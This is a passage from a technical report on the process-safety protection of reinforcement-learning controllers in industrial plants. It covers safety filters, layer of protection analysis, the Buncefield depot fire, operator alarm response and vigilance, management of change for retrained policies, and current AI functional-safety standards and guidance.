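An owner can also do without a filter and instead test a policy thoroughly before installing it. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test that approves a policy, rejects it, or leaves the plant on conventional control when the evidence is unclear. In simulations of a papermaking line and a standard model chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, allowing up to a 10% chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved. A policy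 counts as unsafe only if it fails in more than 5% of the test scenarios, and the guarantee holds only for the mixture of operating conditions the owner specified beforehand.

### Whether a filter adds protection

The best argument for filters is that they catch combinations that separate clamps let through, such as an inflow of 12 and an outflow of 8 on a nearly full tank. A filter also works with any policy, so if Yokogawa replaces the policy on a column, as it probably did at Yokkaichi in 2022, the same filter can check the new one. The filter need not make the policy less profitable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained together with a sufficiently permissive filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy.

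Critics can reply that real plants rarely meet the assumptions. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) warns that strict limits often leave the optimisation with no solution because of sensor noise or behaviour missing from the model. If the tank's outlet passes half a cubic metre an hour less than the model assumes, the level can rise from 2.30 to 2.31 metres in five minutes. This is not dangerous, but the level already breaks the limit, so the filter cannot find an acceptable plan. Engineers usually respond by allowing small violations but penalising them heavily in the optimisation. The filter then keeps working but no longer guarantees the original limit.

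The other objection is that somebody has to keep the filter's model current as the plant changes. Updates can also cause problems. A governor can normally leave the setpoint unchanged, but *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains that the old setpoint may no longer be acceptable under a new model. Simpler checks are easier to run but miss more. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a temperature target passes every rule and only a simulation would reveal that the plant can't reach it because its cooling is already at full power.

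Model error and the need for upkeep weaken filters much more in some applications than in others. A model of a tank's level needs only the floor area and two flow measurements, and the floor area doesn't change. A moderate flow error lasting five minutes moves the level by about a centimetre, which a 20-centimetre margin easily covers. A filter for such a tank is cheap and would stop the overflow that the clamps allow. Plants that already run MPC also suit filters, because they have a model and people who maintain it. By contrast, a filter for a reactor with poorly understood chemistry might need such a wide margin that a tight conventional limit would do nearly as well.

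A filter with a wrong model can also replace a safe action with a dangerous one. The fixed clamps should therefore come after the filter, so that they limit its output as well as the policy's. The owner should also not widen the clamps just because there is a filter, since a wrong model could let the policy use the extra range.

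## Alarms, interlocks and operators as barriers

If a bad value passes the limits on a learned controller's output, the remaining defences include an operator who responds to an alarm and a trip that shuts off the feed. Engineers commonly estimate how much such defences reduce risk with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method based on multiplication. They use it alongside IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the general safety standard IEC 61508. LOPA appears in an informative annex to part 3 of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016), so a company may choose another method.

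### Multiplying the layers

The analysis starts with an initiating event, such as a controller error, that happens $f_0$ times a year. If each layer $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ when the plant needs it, the accident frequency is

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

For a safety function that the plant calls on only occasionally, the SIL sets the range of $p$.

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Accidents reduced by a factor of |
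|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in ten years, operators fail to deal with the alarm one time in ten, and a trip that only just meets SIL 1 also fails one time in ten. The first row below gives the result, and the others change one assumption at a time.

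| Case | Errors a year | Alarm response fails | Trip fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Errors once a year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The alarm also shares the controller's faulty sensor | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The accident frequency rises from once in 1,000 years to once in 10 years, even though the trip is unchanged. If the trip also used the faulty sensor, there would be an accident every year.

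### What an owner may assume about the controller

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that the Process Safety Leadership Group published after a major depot fire, explains how IEC 61511 limits the reliability an owner may claim for a control system. Unless engineers build and manage the system to that standard, the owner can't claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, even if the plant's own records look better.

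The rule suits learned controllers because their records are short. Showing with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than once in ten years requires 30 error-free years, and the record at Yokkaichi covers only four years.

A learned controller can also put more demands on the alarm and trip by running closer to a limit, even if it makes no errors. Suppose ten surges a year reach the 3-metre tank from earlier sections, and the resulting rises in level follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 centimetres. With the setpoint at 2.0 metres, a surge has to raise the level by 80 centimetres to reach the trip at 2.8 metres, which happens $10\,e^{-4} = 0.18$ times a year. With the setpoint at 2.3 metres, a rise of 50 centimetres is enough, and the trip has to act $10\,e^{-2.5} = 0.82$ times a year. The multiplication then gives 4.5 times as many accidents. An owner who calculated the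 risk before installing the controller should therefore count alarms and trips afterwards and compare them with the old rate.

When demands become very frequent, the multiplication itself stops working. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, put the threshold at twice the frequency of testing, so a trip that technicians test once a year should act no more than twice a year. Two of them helped to invent LOPA. If a trip breaks at a rate $\lambda$ and nobody notices until the next test, a time $T$ apart, it is out of order for half the interval on average, and

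$$p = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

A trip with $p = 0.1$ and a yearly test therefore breaks about once in five years. If the controller reaches the trip point ten times a year, multiplying that rate by $p$ gives one accident a year, but the trip breaks too rarely for that, and the correct figure is about 0.2. This is still bad, because the trip has become part of routine control, and an accident follows within about five weeks of its breaking.

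### Tests, bypasses and false precision

A trip's failure probability should cover everything that could stop it from working, including people. Bridges and colleagues object that the usual SIL calculation counts only the instruments. It leaves out human errors, such as a technician forgetting to remove a bypass after maintenance or miscalibrating several sensors in the same way. Suppose the equipment alone fails 0.5% of the time, which is within SIL 2, but the trip is also in bypass 2% of the time. The total failure probability is then about 2.5%, which is only SIL 1.

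The LOPA textbook from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, gives relief valves a failure probability of 0.01 for screening purposes. But when several companies checked the isolation valves next to their relief valves, they found 1% to 4% of them closed, still carrying tags that said they were sealed open. A closed isolation valve makes the relief valve useless, so the committee for a later textbook advised using 0.1 for a relief valve with an isolation valve next to it until the site proves by independent audit that it does better, or installs something more reliable than tags.

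Bridges and colleagues also warn against trusting very low calculated risks. Any one factor may be ten times too high or too low, and the errors may not cancel, because the same managers and technicians look after all the layers. They consider a calculated risk below one accident in 10,000 years unsupportable. They cite licensing studies that predicted one nuclear meltdown per million reactor-years. By their count, about 9,000 reactor-years had produced five publicly known meltdowns, or one per 1,800 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, since it pools very different designs, but it suggests that an owner can't compensate indefinitely for a poor controller by adding layers to the calculation.

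### Buncefield: two devices and one maintenance system

The depot fire happened at Buncefield, north of London, in December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the British regulators' account of its causes, describes a tank with a level gauge and a separate high-level switch. In a simple LOPA, these would look like two defences.

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 on a Saturday evening. At 03:05 the gauge reading froze while the tank kept filling. The gauging system's three alarms relied on that reading, so none sounded. The high-level switch, which had its own sensor, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the inlet valves, but it didn't respond either. Petrol started spilling from the roof at 05:37. Soon after 06:00 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate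 was quiet early on a Sunday.

The alarms deserved no credit in a LOPA, because they shared the gauge. The switch failed for a different reason. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position after each test, but the maintenance contractor thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch after a routine test, so the testing meant to keep the switch reliable probably disabled it.

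The gauge and the switch had separate sensors, but the same contractor maintained both, and the site's managers kept no effective record of faults in either. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. An assumed rate of one failure in ten years would have been too low by a factor of 500, although not every failure could have caused an overflow, because the tank wasn't always filling.

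Supervisors also used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, and when storage was short they sometimes let the level pass the highest alarm. An alarm used this way no longer signals that something has gone wrong. A learned controller would have the same effect if it regularly filled a tank to its alarm level to use the full capacity.

The supervisors had plenty of time to act in the two and a half hours between the gauge freezing and the overflow, but no sign that they needed to. Their one screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. They also couldn't see the flow in the pipeline, and nobody told them when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour. Had they known the flow, they could have calculated that the level should be rising. The gauging system could compare a tank's intended and actual movement,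 but it appears nobody had set up this function correctly for Tank 912, according to a technical paper on the website of the JRC, the European Commission's research centre.

The screen also had a red emergency stop button that was meant to close the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. The owner of a learned controller should therefore test its stop button on the real plant and confirm that the conventional controls take over.

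### Answering an alarm

The Process Safety Leadership Group divides an operator's response into four tasks: noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and doing it. If each task succeeds 97% of the time and failures are independent, the whole response succeeds $0.97^4$, or 89%, of the time. That is below the 90% in the LOPA example, which is also the most an owner can claim for an ordinary alarm. To claim more, the owner would have to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety function that meets IEC 61511. The group advises against claiming SIL 2 or higher for anything that relies on an operator's response.

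Time is often the hardest condition to meet. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) usually allows operators at most half the time available before the accident. He also wants this allowance to be more than 10 minutes if they have to go out into the plant, and more than 5 minutes if they can do everything from the control room. Training material from Purdue University suggests about 20 minutes between the alarm and the hazard.

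Whether there is enough time on the 3-metre tank depends on what the controller has done. In this example, the inflow is 12 cubic metres an hour, the alarm is set at 2.6 metres and the trip has failed.

| Outflow chosen by the controller | Rise in level | Time from alarm to overflow | Half that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cubic metres an hour | 1 metre an hour | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 8 cubic metres an hour | 2 metres an hour | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
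| None | 6 metres an hour | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

By Bridges's criteria, an operator could deal with the first case from anywhere and the second only from the control room, but could not deal with the third. The alarm can therefore be credited as a barrier only if something prevents the controller from shutting the outlet. A minimum outflow of 8 leaves the operator time to act, although it can't stop the tank from overflowing. An owner who later loosens that limit also weakens the alarm, perhaps without noticing.

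The credit also depends on practice. Bridges says that each operator may need to practice each alarm once a year, at least at first, because operators often won't have time to look up a procedure. A plant needs about 30 successful drills in a row to support a claim of fewer than one failure in ten, about the same number of tests as for equipment. With 15 operators, it could complete the drills in two years. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with do no such testing, so those companies' figure of 0.1 is largely an assumption.

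Too many alarms at once can also overwhelm operators. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes an hour-long test of refinery operators and pipeline controllers at 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes. The researchers chose these rates because an earlier study had found no effect below ten. Such tests suit a plant during an upset, but they are less informative about an operator who gets one alarm after watching a learned controller work well for three months, because people in a test know that alarms are coming.

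### Watching a controller that is usually right

Psychologists have studied this quieter situation since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved in small regular steps and occasionally took a double one. They missed more of the double steps after the first half-hour. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested people who had to supervise an automatic system while doing other tasks by hand. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. These were laboratory tasks, and a trained operator with a stake in the plant may do better. But a good learned controller rarely fails and behaves consistently for long periods, and these properties made failures hard to notice in both experiments.

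Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn how the plant behaves, but leaves them to take control when conditions are unusual. Operators then need more skill than before, despite having had less practice. CISA and its partner agencies list this loss of skill as a risk of using AI in plants, along with the possibility that staff miss safety information because the AI missed it.

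Loss of skill matters most where people have to take over by hand, as at Yokkaichi. The owner of such a plant could schedule regular shifts of manual operation, much as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The plant would lose some of the steam saving during those shifts, but they would also provide a new comparison between the policy and the operators.

### Approving each value or holding a stop button

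An operator who approves every value is checking another party's work, and the Process Safety Leadership Group is sceptical about how much such checks achieve. People may be reluctant to check a colleague, or may assume that someone experienced has got it right. The group wants a plant to explain how the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. It expects both to make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong information.

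On this test, approval works well for some errors and badly for others. An operator may know that a crew is about to shut down the next unit, which the policy cannot sense, and reject a setpoint that would be fine on any other day. But if a level sensor has stuck at 2.0 metres, the operator and the policy get the same reading, and the proposed value looks reasonable. Showing an independent second reading next to the suggestion would probably improve the check more than telling operators to be careful.

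Frequent suggestions make operator approval less effective. If a suggestion arrives every five minutes, reviewing each for one minute takes nearly five hours a day. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, operators will face a dangerous one only about every five weeks. These conditions are close to those in Mackworth's experiment, and operators may well end up approving suggestions out of habit.

In LOPA, operator approval may add no credit beyond that given for alarm response. If an operator's mistake starts a scenario, Bridges gives no credit for the same operator responding correctly later, because the tiredness or misunderstanding behind the mistake may still be there. Bridges and colleagues extend this to the whole shift, which can be credited only once in a scenario. Suppose the policy proposes ten dangerous setpoints a year and the trip fails one time in ten. If operators catch nine of the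 ten at the approval stage, there are $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ accidents a year. If the policy writes setpoints directly and the same operators respond correctly to nine alarms in ten, the result is also 0.1. Using both approval and alarm response doesn't reduce the figure to 0.01, because that would count the shift twice.

The real benefit of approval is probably greater than this. Rejecting a value stops it before it can disturb the plant, but by the time an alarm sounds, a disturbance is already under way and time is short. If approval is required and the operator is called away, the old setpoint also stays in place, whereas a controller in closed-loop mode keeps writing values unless someone or something stops it. Japan's plant-safety guideline accordingly sets less strict requirements for a component whose decisions a person confirms.

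A stop button takes less attention, but it works only if the operator notices a problem in time, feels free to act and has a working fallback. Operators may not feel free to act. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, they telephoned to ask whether they could stop the policy. A written rule could remove the doubt, for instance by requiring a stop whenever the level stays outside its band for five minutes. The control system can apply such a precise rule automatically, as Google's and Trane's did, and operators can keep the button for problems that nobody foresaw.

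### Changing the model

Plants normally review a modification before making it, a procedure called management of change. Buncefield's operator had no such formal procedure when it replaced the high-level switches in 2004. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that one would typically have included an engineering assessment and a check of which other procedures, such as testing, had to change. A proper review of the testing procedure might well have revealed what the padlock was for.

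Retraining a policy can look like a minor change because the new version runs on the same computer, reads the same sensors and writes to the same valves. The Process Safety Leadership Group says the ceiling on claims for control systems exists partly because small changes to their software may not get the scrutiny that changes to a safety system would. A sensible review of a retrained policy would repeat the tests that the old version passed, compare the two versions on past upsets, and check whether the new one runs closer to an alarm. It would also keep the old version ready to reinstall. CISA and its partners advise refining models in simulation before installing them, and moving them to the production plant only after enough testing elsewhere.

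If a policy is retrained every day, as BCOOLER's was, engineers have no time to review each version. They can instead review the retraining procedure once, along with a set of automatic tests that every new version must pass. The limits, alarms and trips must then be adequate for any policy that retraining could produce, including a bad one. This approach is reasonable for a building's chillers, but in a plant that could release hydrogen sulphide, a fixed policy with occasional, thorough reviews is much easier to justify.

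Changes to the plant need the same attention, even if the policy stays the same. Throughput at Buncefield had quadrupled since the late 1960s, partly because the site took over a neighbouring terminal's business in 2002. An alarm setting that gives ten minutes' warning at 550 cubic metres an hour gives only about six at 900. The settings also need protection. At Buncefield everyone in the control room could change them, though this played no known part in the accident. A learned controller should have no access to the alarm and trip settings that guard against its mistakes.

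### Current standards and official guidance

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is the main international document on AI and functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The plants and buildings in earlier sections mostly fit the second case, since their trips and interlocks contain no learned component. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements that an owner could claim to meet. BSI, the British standards body, still listed it as current in August 2026.

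Its successor will be the TS 22440 series, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024. DIN, the German standards body, says it is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61511. According to a proposal published by BSI, the scope is the same as before and includes how security threats can affect safety. The consultation on a committee draft of part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published by early December 2026, so an owner who wants binding requirements for a learned controller still has to work from the general standards.

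The 2025 principles from CISA and its partners are also advisory, but more direct. They recommend that owners "limit active control" of industrial equipment by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. They urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies also advise owners to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set performance and safety thresholds for switching back. They are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

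A strict reading of the advice on human involvement counts against every closed-loop deployment described so far. But the agencies also suggest using safety thresholds or other sensors to bring a person in when AI is changing the control logic, which implies that they don't expect someone to approve every value. A controller that works within fixed limits and hands over automatically when a threshold is crossed seems compatible with this looser reading. The wording allows either reading, so an owner will have to decide which one a regulator or insurer would accept.

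The agencies expect that as a plant gains experience, its software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns across many readings. Anomaly detection could reveal a stuck gauge hours before a tank overflows, so it is well worth adding. But it is a much weaker replacement for a fixed threshold, because it is hard to estimate how often it would miss a dangerous condition, and a LOPA requires that estimate. A fixed threshold is easier to check because a technician can, for example, test a trip at 2.8 metres by raising the float.
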